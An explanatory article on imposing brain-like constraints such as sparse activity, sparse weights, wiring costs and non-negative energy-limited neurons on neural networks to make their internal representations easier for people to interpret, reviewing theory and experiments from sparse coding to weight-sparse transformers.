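# Imposing brain-like constraints on AI systems to make their representations easier for humans to interpret

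## Which limits brains have and why copying them might make networks readable

Brain-like constraints make an artificial neural network work under some of the limits of a nervous system. In a brain, few neurons fire at any moment, each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, long connections take a lot of material and energy, and different regions do partly different jobs. Ordinary artificial networks mostly lack these limits, and people find it very hard to work out what such networks compute. Researchers hope that adding the limits will produce networks whose internal workings a person can understand. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of that field tries to decode finished networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability-by-design"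 for building a network to be legible from the start.

### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a calculation made of many small, similar steps called neurons, or units. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with an offset called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer with input x produces h = σ(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases and σ is the simple function. A representation is the pattern of activity h that encodes something about the network's input.

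Nobody chooses the weights by hand. The programmer picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a training algorithm adjusts every weight a little at a time to bring that number down. The programmer can also add a penalty on some property of the network itself, which is known as regularisation:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

λ sets how much the penalty counts. The two most familiar penalties are L1, the sum of the absolute values of all weights, and L2, the sum of their squares. Many brain-like constraints are penalties of this kind. Others are hard rules, such as a cap on the number of nonzero weights. Without such a rule, training usually produces a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

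### Why dense models are hard to read

Reading a network would be easy if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for red and another only for a dog's snout. Some real neurons behave like this, and researchers call them monosemantic, but they seem to be rare in large language models, which predict text. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are far more common. Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron also requires that changing its activity changes what the model does about each of those things.

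The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in its activity. For example, suppose a network stores two features, with strengths x₁ and x₂, as the single number h = x₁ − x₂, and later neurons recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, the first neuron outputs exactly x₁ and the second outputs zero. Errors arise only when both features are present. If each appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear on about 1 input in 10,000.

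Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress many artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. A network with five features and room for two kept only the two most important when the features were present most of the time. As the features became rarer, networks of this type began to store extra ones at overlapping angles, sometimes in the same opposed pairs as in the example above. This suggests that a dense model noisily simulates a much larger, sparser network. Superposition has been demonstrated in these toy networks but is still a hypothesis in real language models. Barez and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. So a constraint that removed superposition entirely might still leave some neurons with several meanings.

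To explain a behaviour, a reader has to understand individual neurons and also find the circuit, the neurons and connections that together carry out the behaviour. In a fully connected model, two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million weights between them, so following the connections from one neuron soon leads to the whole network.

### The brain's limits and their artificial counterparts

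A biological neuron signals by firing spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and it must use energy after each one to pump sodium ions back out. According to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, the brain's energy supply allows about five spikes per neuron per second in rat cortex and less than one in human cortex. The exact human figure is open to doubt because it draws partly on work by Peter Lennie, who also estimated that under 1% of the brain's neurons can be substantially active at once. *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* rejects that estimate because it is based on the energy used by spikes in cold-blooded animals, and spikes in warm-blooded animals use less. They still use a lot of energy, though, and recordings from sensory cortex do show sparse activity, with few neurons firing at once and each firing rarely.

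Connections are scarce too. The map of a whole fruit-fly brain in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* has 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections, counting a connection only where at least five synapses join two neurons. That is about 20 outgoing connections per neuron, or roughly one in 6,000 of the possible connections.

The length of a brain's connections matters as well as their number, since a long fibre takes up material, volume, energy and time. *Network architectures supporting learnability* reports that, of 40,000,000 possible layouts for the nematode worm's clusters of nerve cells, the real one needs the least total wiring. But the same review describes evidence that in macaques, having few steps between neurons matters more than having short wires. *The neuroanatomical organization of the hypothalamus* also treats the brain's wiring as a compromise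 between using few resources and functioning well. An artificial network that only minimised wiring would therefore be a poor copy of a brain.

The last limit is that the brain carries out different functions in different places. In vision, the standard example, one pathway along the lower side of the brain identifies an object and another along the upper side locates it. This regional specialisation may result partly from the need to limit wiring and may partly be a separate limit. The early experiments described below were meant to distinguish these two explanations.

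| Limit in the brain | Artificial counterpart | How researchers impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Each spike costs energy | Activation sparsity: few neurons are active on any one input | Penalise or cap activity |
| Each neuron has few partners | Weight sparsity: most connection strengths are exactly zero | Keep only the largest weights during training |
| Long fibres cost volume, energy and time | Wiring cost: a penalty that grows with a connection's strength and length | Give every neuron a position in an assigned space |
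| Nearby cells respond to similar things | Topography: units placed near each other respond alike | Reward similarity between neighbours |
| Regions do partly different jobs | Modules: groups of units that interact mostly with each other | Build separate parts, or train the network to divide |

Weight sparsity (having few connections) is easy to confuse with activation sparsity (rarely firing), but a neuron can have either without the other. For example, a neuron with only five connections might be active on every input.

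An AI method can also share a constraint with the brain without taking it from neuroscience. *Brain-inspired modular training*, which penalises long connections, does draw on the brain, as its name indicates, but weight-sparse transformers do not. (A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models.) Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, start from superposition and reason that if a dense model approximates a larger, untangled sparse network, one can try training a sparse network directly. Their results are therefore evidence about whether sparsity makes networks easier to interpret, but only weak evidence about whether resembling a brain does.

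### The symmetry argument

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), which introduced brain-inspired modular training, offers a reason why artificial networks lack the orderly arrangement of brains. Shuffling the neurons in one layer of an ordinary network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. If P is the shuffle, the network W₂σ(W₁x + b) becomes W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x + Pb). Because σ acts on each neuron separately, P passes through it and cancels with P⁻¹. The L1 and L2 penalties also stay the same, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A layer of just ten neurons therefore has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and nothing in training favours a tidy one.

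In a brain, if two neurons that exchange signals move apart, the fibre between them has to be longer. Liu and colleagues imitate this by giving each neuron coordinates and multiplying the penalty on each weight, |w|, by the length of its connection, d. The total penalty is the sum of d|w| over all connections. Swapping two neurons now changes this total, which is lower when neurons that work together are side by side. As Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, the coordinates are used only to calculate the penalty. They don't shorten the distance signals travel in the computer that runs the network.

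The symmetry argument explains a missing layout better than missing modules. Shuffling neurons within a layer doesn't change which neurons connect to which, so an ordinary network could in principle consist of separate clusters whose members are scattered through each layer. Liu and colleagues conjecture that symmetry leads to a lack of modules. Distance certainly makes modules more visible, because a person can see a cluster that sits in one place.

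### Experiments before 2015

The idea that brains use sparse, interpretable signals goes back at least to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow in 1961. In the 1990s it became a working method called sparse coding. *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing* describes the aim as finding the sparsest representation that still reconstructs the data with little error. Formally, this means finding a dictionary D of basic patterns and a list of coefficients z such that Dz is close to the data and very few entries of z differ from zero. Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied this to natural images in 1996 and found that the resulting patterns matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. The same mathematics now underlies the sparse autoencoder, which decomposes the activity of a finished network and so places no limit on the network itself.

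In separate early work on wiring, Jacobs and Jordan (1992, *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*) trained networks with a built-in preference for short connections on tasks that included reporting what an object is and where it is. The networks tended to split tasks into subtasks, and their units developed local receptive fields (each responded to a small area of the input) and map-like arrangements.

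That task shows why a split might help. In a version by the psychologist Jay Rueckl and colleagues, a network with 18 hidden neurons, those between input and output, sees one of nine objects in one of nine positions and must identify both the object ("what") and its position ("where"). A weight used for both questions may need to rise for one and fall for the other. Separate groups of neurons avoid this conflict, and the best design gave 14 neurons to the harder "what" question and four to "where". Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, objected that Jacobs and Jordan had fixed the positions of the units by hand, in a way that made separate modules likely. In their own networks, simulated evolution set the architecture and training set the weights. These networks reached nearly the same division as the best design, with about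 12 neurons for "what", five for "where" and one for both. Later work with other learning algorithms also cast doubt on the 1992 result by failing to reproduce it.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, gave the idea a stronger test. They evolved small networks, with at most 14 hidden neurons, to detect whether a target pattern appeared on both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input. Selection favoured accuracy alone in one condition, and both accuracy and a low connection cost, defined as the summed squared length of all connections, in the other. They ran each condition 50 times for 25,000 generations and scored the winning networks on Q, which measures how much more connections fall within clusters than would be expected by chance. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The two halves of the input fell into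 different modules in 56% of the runs with the connection cost and in none of the runs without it. The connection cost did not reduce accuracy, as the median network scored 100% with it and 98% without it.

Two control experiments by Clune and colleagues matter for the later work. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of their length, gave much the same result, so these networks did not need a penalty on distance to become modular. The penalty also raised Q, the modularity score, on a task that does not divide into parts. A network can therefore look modular when its modules have no separate jobs to do, and a module should be called functional only if it does a distinct job. Clune and colleagues also remark that modular networks are easier to understand, which is plausible for networks this small, but they did not measure it.

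### The premise, its rival and three different goals

Much of this work assumes that the brain's way of representing things comes from its physical limits, so imposing those limits on an artificial network should reproduce it. The rival view is that it comes from the statistics of the world, in which case any sufficiently capable network should develop it without those limits. One version of this view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, holds that networks trained independently on similar tasks come to resemble one another inside. Barez and colleagues judge that there is good support for the claim that different models reuse similar algorithms, but much less for the claim that their representations converge, because the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile. The two views are compatible. Olshausen and Field, for example, needed both a sparsity limit and natural images to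 get their match with visual cortex.

The case for legibility can survive even if the premise is false. A network with fewer connections leaves fewer to trace, whatever brains are like. It helps here to keep apart three goals that often travel together:

- a human inspector can read what the network computes;
- the network represents things as people do;
- the network's activity predicts recordings from brains.

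Making a network readable, making it represent things as people do, and making it predict brain recordings are three different goals. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no thresholds, is very readable, but nobody considers it a model of human thought. A human brain trivially represents things as people do, yet it isn't readable in the sense interpretability researchers mean. Seet and colleagues concede this and attribute it to a mismatch between what biological neurons compute and the functions people use in mathematics. A network can also predict brain recordings without being readable. The usual test fits a weighted sum of the network's units to each recorded signal, and that sum can use information spread across a thousand polysemantic neurons almost as well as information in one neuron with a single meaning. There is now direct evidence on how far the three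 goals diverge.

Even the first goal has a limit that no constraint obviously removes. A neuron could be perfectly monosemantic and still mean nothing to the person looking at it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that people have no word for.

### How researchers measure legibility

One common measure is circuit size. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (individual neurons and similar small parts) that still performs it to a fixed standard. They counted the edges, meaning the nonzero weights, among those nodes and treated a lower count as better.

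Another measure is the share of neurons that a person, or another AI model, can describe. The describer looks at the inputs that excite a neuron most and tries to name what they have in common. This takes little work, but a label that fits the neuron's strongest responses may not fit its weaker ones.

Ablation tests check whether part of a network contributes to a behaviour. The experimenter switches a neuron off, by setting it to zero or holding it at its average, and observes which behaviours fail. A proposed circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is off, and necessary if the behaviour collapses when only the circuit is off. Passing both tests is good evidence that the experimenter has found the right parts, but weaker evidence that they have correctly described what those parts do. Judging the description requires a measure of faithfulness,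 the degree to which an explanation matches what the full network does beyond giving the right output. Gao and colleagues accept that holding neurons at their average is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They also call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unresolved whether sparsity is the correct proxy for interpretability. This is most concerning when sparsity is both the constraint on a model and the measure used to evaluate it. Gao and colleagues' search removes nodes but keeps every weight between the remaining ones, so a circuit from a dense model will by construction have more edges than a circuit with the same nodes from a sparse model. Some of the sparse model's advantage in edge count therefore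 follows from the definition, so the hand-checked circuits and ablation tests are more informative than the edge count alone.

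## How limits on neural activity make single neurons stand for single things

A biological neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, and every spike uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that these two constraints can be enough to give each neuron in a simple network a single meaning. Both have familiar counterparts in machine learning. The ReLU function keeps activity at zero or above, and programmers can add a penalty on the neurons' squared activity to the loss, alongside the usual L2 penalty on the weights.

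The proof concerns data that vary along a few factors, such as an object's colour and position. Whittington and colleagues call a network disentangled if each neuron depends on at most one factor, though several neurons may depend on the same one. This is close to what interpretability researchers mean by monosemantic, except that the experimenter knows the factors in advance.

### Why a mixed neuron costs more energy

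Consider a neuron that responds to two factors, s₁ and s₂, each of which averages zero and ranges from −a to a:

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

Since z must never be negative, the bias b has to be large enough to offset the most negative value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. If the factors are independent, both terms will sometimes be at their minimum together, so the smallest bias that works is a(|w₁| + |w₂|). The average of z² is the variance of z plus b², and with this bias b² is a²w₁² + a²w₂² + 2a²|w₁||w₂|. For two neurons that each handled one factor, the squared biases would add up to only a²w₁² + a²w₂². Mixing the factors in one neuron therefore adds 2a²|w₁||w₂| to the average, and this term is zero only if one of the weights is zero.

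For a whole layer, the average total of the squared activities is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

Here Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j, σ² is the variance of each factor, and the sum runs over all neurons and all pairs of different factors k and l. C is the total variance of the neurons' activity. Whittington and colleagues hold C fixed because otherwise the network could minimize its energy use by keeping every neuron silent. With C fixed, only the sum can change, and it reaches zero when each neuron encodes at most one factor.

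Suppose two neurons must encode two factors so that a later layer can recover both exactly. A separate code gives each factor its own neuron, with z₁ = s₁ + b₁ and z₂ = s₂ + b₂. A 45-degree mixture uses z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b₁ and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b₂. Each bias is just large enough to keep its neuron from going negative, and activity is measured as the average of z₁² + z₂². Both codes have the same total variance and need equally large weights to recover the factors, so any difference in activity comes from the biases.

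Suppose the factors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/3. In the separate code, each neuron needs a bias of 1, and the pair's total mean squared activity is 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 8/3. In the mixture, both sums can fall as low as −√2, so each neuron needs a bias of √2, and the total is 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3.

### Extreme values matter more than independence

Real factors are rarely independent. For example, boats are usually near water. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption of independence and found that whether single neurons represent single factors depends mainly on whether the factors' extreme values occur together.

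Suppose s₁ and s₂ are each either 1 or −1 and agree on 80% of inputs, giving a correlation of 0.6. Each factor now has a variance of 1. The mean squared activity, summed over both neurons, is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for the separate code. For the mixture it is 6, because the total variance is still 2 but each neuron adds a squared bias of 2. Despite the strong correlation, every combination of extremes still occurs, and the mixed neurons need the large bias to handle them.

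Now suppose the factors are uniform over the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1. They are uncorrelated, but s₁ can reach −1 only when s₂ is 0. Each has a variance of 1/6. The separate neurons still need biases of 1, so their total mean squared activity is 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 7/3. The mixed sums never fall below −1/√2, so the mixed neurons need biases of only 1/√2, and their total is 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 4/3.

| Values the factors take | One neuron per factor | 45-degree mixture | Cheaper code |
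|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform on [−1, 1] | 8/3 | 14/3 | Separate |
| Four corners only, correlation 0.6 | 4 | 6 | Separate |
| Uniform on a diamond, correlation 0 | 7/3 | 4/3 | Mixed |

Dorrell and colleagues also give the exact condition. Take two factors that average zero, with signs chosen so that each one's lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. For codes that are linear in the factors, the cheapest one separates them if, and only if, every pair of nonzero weights satisfies

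(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

where ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average of the product. On the diamond, weights of 1 and 1 give 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. Because it depends on minimum values, a single example can decide the matter. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting one point switched the best code from separate to mixed.

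They then checked whether the same pattern appears in ordinary nonlinear networks, using a version of the what-and-where task from the early wiring experiments. The network saw an image with one lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and which of nine positions it held within that region ("what"). When all combinations were equally common, the hidden neurons separated the two answers, but only in networks with ReLUs and penalties on activity and weights. Removing the corner combinations from the data made the neurons increasingly mixed, while removing the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners in place disrupted this separation less than removing corners did, at the same level of statistical dependence.

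The theory also explains why two experiments on grid cells gave different results. These cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around, coded only for position in one 2019 experiment with rewards but shifted towards the rewards in another. In the second experiment, the rewards stayed in fixed places for the day, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. The first also included periods with randomly placed rewards. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced both results in a recurrent network, one that feeds its activity back into itself. Separate neurons coded for position and reward until every simulated room had its rewards in fixed places.

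In another simulation, they trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron came to encode one object. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons encoding the third would seem to respond to both of the known ones. This is a concern for anyone who labels neurons, because a neuron can look polysemantic when the person studying it is missing a concept.

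One rare example can matter so much because the theory assumes that the network must reproduce its factors perfectly. A network that is allowed to make small errors ignores very improbable examples.

Unlike the factors above, many features of text are absent most of the time, which strengthens the case for giving each feature its own neuron. Suppose two features are each present, at strength 1, on a random 1% of inputs. Separate neurons need no bias, and their mean squared activities add up to 0.02. In the 45-degree mixture, the neuron that subtracts one feature from the other must have an activity of 1/√2 on nearly every input, and the total is 0.52, or 26 times as much. This calculation assumes there is a neuron for every feature.

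### Where the energy argument breaks down

The published version of Whittington and colleagues' main theorem was too broad. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted an error in the proof, they restricted the theorem to codes in which each neuron's activity is a linear function of the factors. Their counterexample uses four neurons in opposed pairs. In one pair, one neuron fires when s₁ + s₂ is positive and the other when it is negative. The second pair does the same for s₁ − s₂. None of the neurons needs a bias, because each is inactive when its sum has the wrong sign. With independent factors uniform on [−1, 1], this mixed code has an activity penalty of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with read-out weights of the same total size.

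When each opposed pair of neurons handles a single factor, the energy use is also 2/3, because it equals the average of s₁² + s₂² however the code is rotated. Minimizing energy therefore doesn't favor the readable version. ReLU networks can easily build such pairs, so evidence that these networks separate factors has to come from experiments.

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on inputs that mixed six independent factors. A network with one hidden layer separated the factors only when it had all the constraints at once. In networks with five hidden layers and nonlinearly distorted inputs, the early layers still mixed the factors and the later ones separated them. They also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on pictures of simple 3D scenes with six known factors. The constrained version generally separated the factors better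 than β-VAE, a standard method for this purpose. These results are decent evidence for small tasks, although every experiment used data built from independent factors.

A sparsity penalty on activity does not have the same effect by itself, though people often equate sparsity with low energy. If the independent uniform factors are encoded with negative activity allowed, and the penalty is the sum of absolute activities, the separate code has an average penalty of 1 and the 45-degree mixture about 0.94, so the penalty favours mixing. Whittington and colleagues confirmed in simulations that sparsity penalties on activity, and on weights, did not separate continuous factors. A sparsity penalty on activity did produce readable neurons when the data were themselves sparse, consisting of six categories with only one present at a time.

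### Enough neurons, or too few

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extend the theory to networks trained to classify and study what happens when there are too few neurons. They assume that the data come from latent variables, the underlying quantities that a good representation should recover. Let n be the number of latent variables and m the number of neurons. The labels may depend on only some combinations of the latent variables, and n′ is the number of independent combinations that affect the labels.

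If m is at least n′, every network that reaches the lowest possible loss represents those combinations linearly, at least in the part of its activity that the output layer uses. A single neuron could still represent any mixture of the combinations, which would make it hard to interpret, because rotating the activity and the output weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged.

Requiring neural activity to be non-negative and to use as little energy as possible can make each neuron stand for one latent variable. Zhou and Klindt prove this for data in which the label comes first and shapes the latent variables, as when somebody decides to write a 7 and then draws it. The proof assumes that the latent variables are non-negative and exponentially distributed, so they are usually small, and that there are exactly as many neurons as latent variables. In the optimal network that uses the least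 energy, each neuron's activity is then one latent variable multiplied by a positive number. Intuitively, a neuron that subtracted one variable from another would sometimes go negative, and a neuron that added two would use extra energy whenever both were high.

The proof also requires equally common classes, the same amount of randomness within each class, a fixed variance of activity, and training that finds the true optimum. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, moderate violations of several of these assumptions weakened the result only slightly, but allowing latent variables to be negative weakened it a lot. Networks with a ReLU output and sparse, non-negative latent variables slowly learned to represent one variable per neuron, while networks without the ReLU kept mixing variables within neurons.

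A network can have fewer neurons than latent variables, but still at least n′. This can happen when a person labels an existing image, since the label may depend only on a compressed summary of what is in it. The network then needs to keep only that summary, and its neurons carry mixtures of latent variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that the individual variables are still recoverable if few are active at once and no two such sparse patterns produce the same neural activity. A decoder can then search for the one sparse pattern that fits the activity. This is the theoretical case for sparse autoencoders, which search for such patterns in trained networks.

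The shortage is worse when the network has fewer neurons (m) than the number of latent variables the labels depend on (n′). The network then cannot keep all the information relevant to the labels, and the best code is generally a nonlinear distortion of the latent variables. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones with two, four or six neurons, and both did almost perfectly with eight or ten neurons.

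Even when the latent variables can be recovered in principle, recovery may be imperfect in practice. When Zhou and Klindt gave the decoder the true latent variables during training, it recovered them almost perfectly. Without that information, which a sparse autoencoder also lacks, its estimates had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables if only one was active at a time, and got notably worse as more became active. If the superposition hypothesis is right about language models, they have more features than neurons, so the guarantee of one feature per neuron does not apply to them.

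Zhou and Klindt also tested whether readable neurons in real systems have close counterparts in other networks trained on similar data, as expected if the neurons have recovered real latent variables. Neurons with higher automated interpretability scores did have better matches in all 12 comparisons among four vision models, with each pair compared in both directions. The pattern was weaker in three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. These results suggest that readable neurons recur across networks. Zhou and Klindt did not test whether limits on activity make neurons readable, because they used existing networks and did not vary those limits.

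### Training neurons to respond to one class

A cruder approach is to train neurons directly to respond to single categories. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this with image classifiers by adding a measure called class selectivity to the loss. It compares a neuron's average response to the class that activates it most with its average response to all the others, and runs from 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. They could adjust the measure's weight in the loss to make training either raise or lower selectivity.

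Raising selectivity reduced accuracy, while lowering it often helped. In ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on small photographs from 200 classes, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Accuracy returned to its original level only when average selectivity had fallen from 0.35 to 0.12, and it declined increasingly below about 0.10. In a smaller network on an easier dataset, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy.

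In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing class-selective neurons early in training seriously harmed the network, while suppressing them later made little difference. They speculate that these neurons begin as simple shortcuts to the answer.

These experiments show that a network can classify well with few neurons devoted to single classes, and that forcing it to have more makes it perform worse. We can conclude less from them about monosemantic neurons in general. A neuron that detects fur is easy to understand but responds to dozens of animal classes, so it scores low on class selectivity. A penalty that pushed it towards one breed of dog could make the network perform worse without making it easier to interpret. The energy argument is different because it doesn't specify in advance what the neurons should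 represent.

### Softmax linear units

The best-known early attempt to apply these ideas to language models used competition between neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the transformer's feedforward layers, the parts that process each token separately, with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers taking most of the total. Multiplying each neuron's activity by its share lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones, much as active cells in the brain inhibit their neighbours. For example, the activity pattern (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The multiplication therefore preserves a feature concentrated in one neuron but weakens one spread over many.

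On its own, this change made neurons much more readable, but the models performed only about as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added an extra LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. With it, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within about 5% of their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

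Some of the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models of one to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers tested 60 neurons from each model, so this is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Adding only the LayerNorm to a 16-layer model gave roughly half the benefit, so not all of the gain came from competition between neurons.

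In the new models, the researchers could interpret things they had struggled with before, especially in early layers. They found a neuron for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

But the LayerNorm that restored performance may also have allowed superposition to return. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread across many neurons, and if nothing else is active, LayerNorm enlarges it again. Later layers can then use a feature that a person looking at SoLU's output would barely notice. One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that appeared to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by hand. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weaker responses were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is consistent with hidden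 features. The researchers worried that someone who studied only the easily interpreted neurons would wrongly believe they had understood everything.

Elhage and colleagues later warned that labels based on a neuron's strongest responses are especially likely to mislead if the model's design encourages those responses to be clean. They no longer think their measure, which uses such labels, is a good guide for designing monosemantic models. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that SoLU tidied up the strongest responses, but poor evidence that it removed superposition. Performance fell without LayerNorm and recovered with it, which is some evidence that the models were relying on superposition.

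### Newer language models with sparse activity

Later designs try to make activity sparse without losing performance. One, sgatlin, uses a gate to switch on a few neurons for each token and makes those neurons purely linear. With the same amount of training computation, it predicted text better than a standard transformer. In a small case study, its active neurons formed clusters with related meanings and helped the model recall facts. Weight-sparse transformers also limit how many neurons are active, but their main constraint is on connections.

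The most explicitly brain-like example is the architecture in *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), from the company Pathway. Its neuron activity is always positive or zero, and few neurons are active at once. Its short-term memory consists of connection strengths that change as it reads, following Hebb's rule that a connection strengthens when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another. Kosowski and colleagues report that the model matched transformers of GPT-2's 2019 design at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They also report monosemantic activity in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, including individual connections that strengthened whenever a particular concept came up in the text.

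It is hard to know how much of this is due to sparse activity, because the Dragon Hatchling differs from a transformer in several ways at once. For example, it has a very large number of neurons for its size, with 32,768 in a version with 24 million parameters. According to Zhou and Klindt, having many neurons could itself make single meanings more likely, as long as activity is also non-negative and energy-efficient. A fair test would vary the number of neurons and the sparsity separately.

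The architecture can have so many neurons because the signals between them pass through a narrow channel, which has just 256 dimensions in that version. This makes the connections harder to interpret than the neurons. Kosowski and colleagues examined a group of 8,192 neurons, which has about 67 million possible connections, and they expect interference from the channel to dominate most of the values. Only 46,820 connections were above the level where they judged real signal to begin. Someone who understood every neuron in the group would still have to work out which of the weaker connections mattered.

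## Language models with almost all connections set to zero

Unlike the Dragon Hatchling, the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI have few connections to trace. In the sparsest model, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports a few dozen connections per neuron, not far from the average in the fruit fly's brain.

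In superposition, features share neurons, so a connection that carries one feature also carries some of another, whether or not that is useful. Researchers call the useless connections interference weights, and a person tracing a circuit through a dense model has to tell them apart from the connections that matter. A member of the OpenAI team argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity, which sets almost all connections to exactly zero, is a very straightforward way to be sure interference weights are absent. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability.

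### How the training works

Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict the next token of Python code. The models have roughly the design of GPT-2, and most have eight layers. Like other transformers, they keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each entry in the list is a residual channel, and every layer reads from the list and adds its results to it. Unlike feedforward layers, attention layers move information between tokens. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value. An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. It then averages the tokens' values, weighted by those shares.

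At each training step, the training algorithm first adjusts all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero. The program then keeps the entries furthest from zero in each table of weights, the same fraction in every table, and sets the rest to zero. A connection that was zero can return if its adjustment is large enough for it to be kept, so training determines which neurons connect as well as how strongly.

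Gao and colleagues found that models were much easier to train if they started dense. They steadily reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. They also limited activity by keeping only the quarter of values furthest from zero at several points in each layer. Some activity sparsity gave smaller circuits at a given level of capability, but too much worsened the trade-off between circuit size and capability.

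The model kept one dense part, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. A person can read this table directly, and because of it the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

### Cutting a model down to one task

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues pruned the trained model until little more than the parts needed for one task remained. Their 20 tasks include deciding whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, and whether a loop began with "for" or "while". The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, single channels of a query, key or value, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. A feedforward neuron with one input and one output therefore counts as three nodes joined by two edges.

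Each node gets an adjustable number between −1 and 1, which acts as a switch. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the program freezes the node's activity at its average over the training data. A training algorithm then adjusts the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimize

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node. An on-off switch gives the algorithm no gradient to follow, so Gao and colleagues substituted a smooth curve when calculating the adjustments. The same switches apply to every token of every prompt, which means that a circuit has to explain a whole task and not just one example of it.

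Finally, they chose the number of nodes so that the circuit just reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They tuned the search's many settings over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

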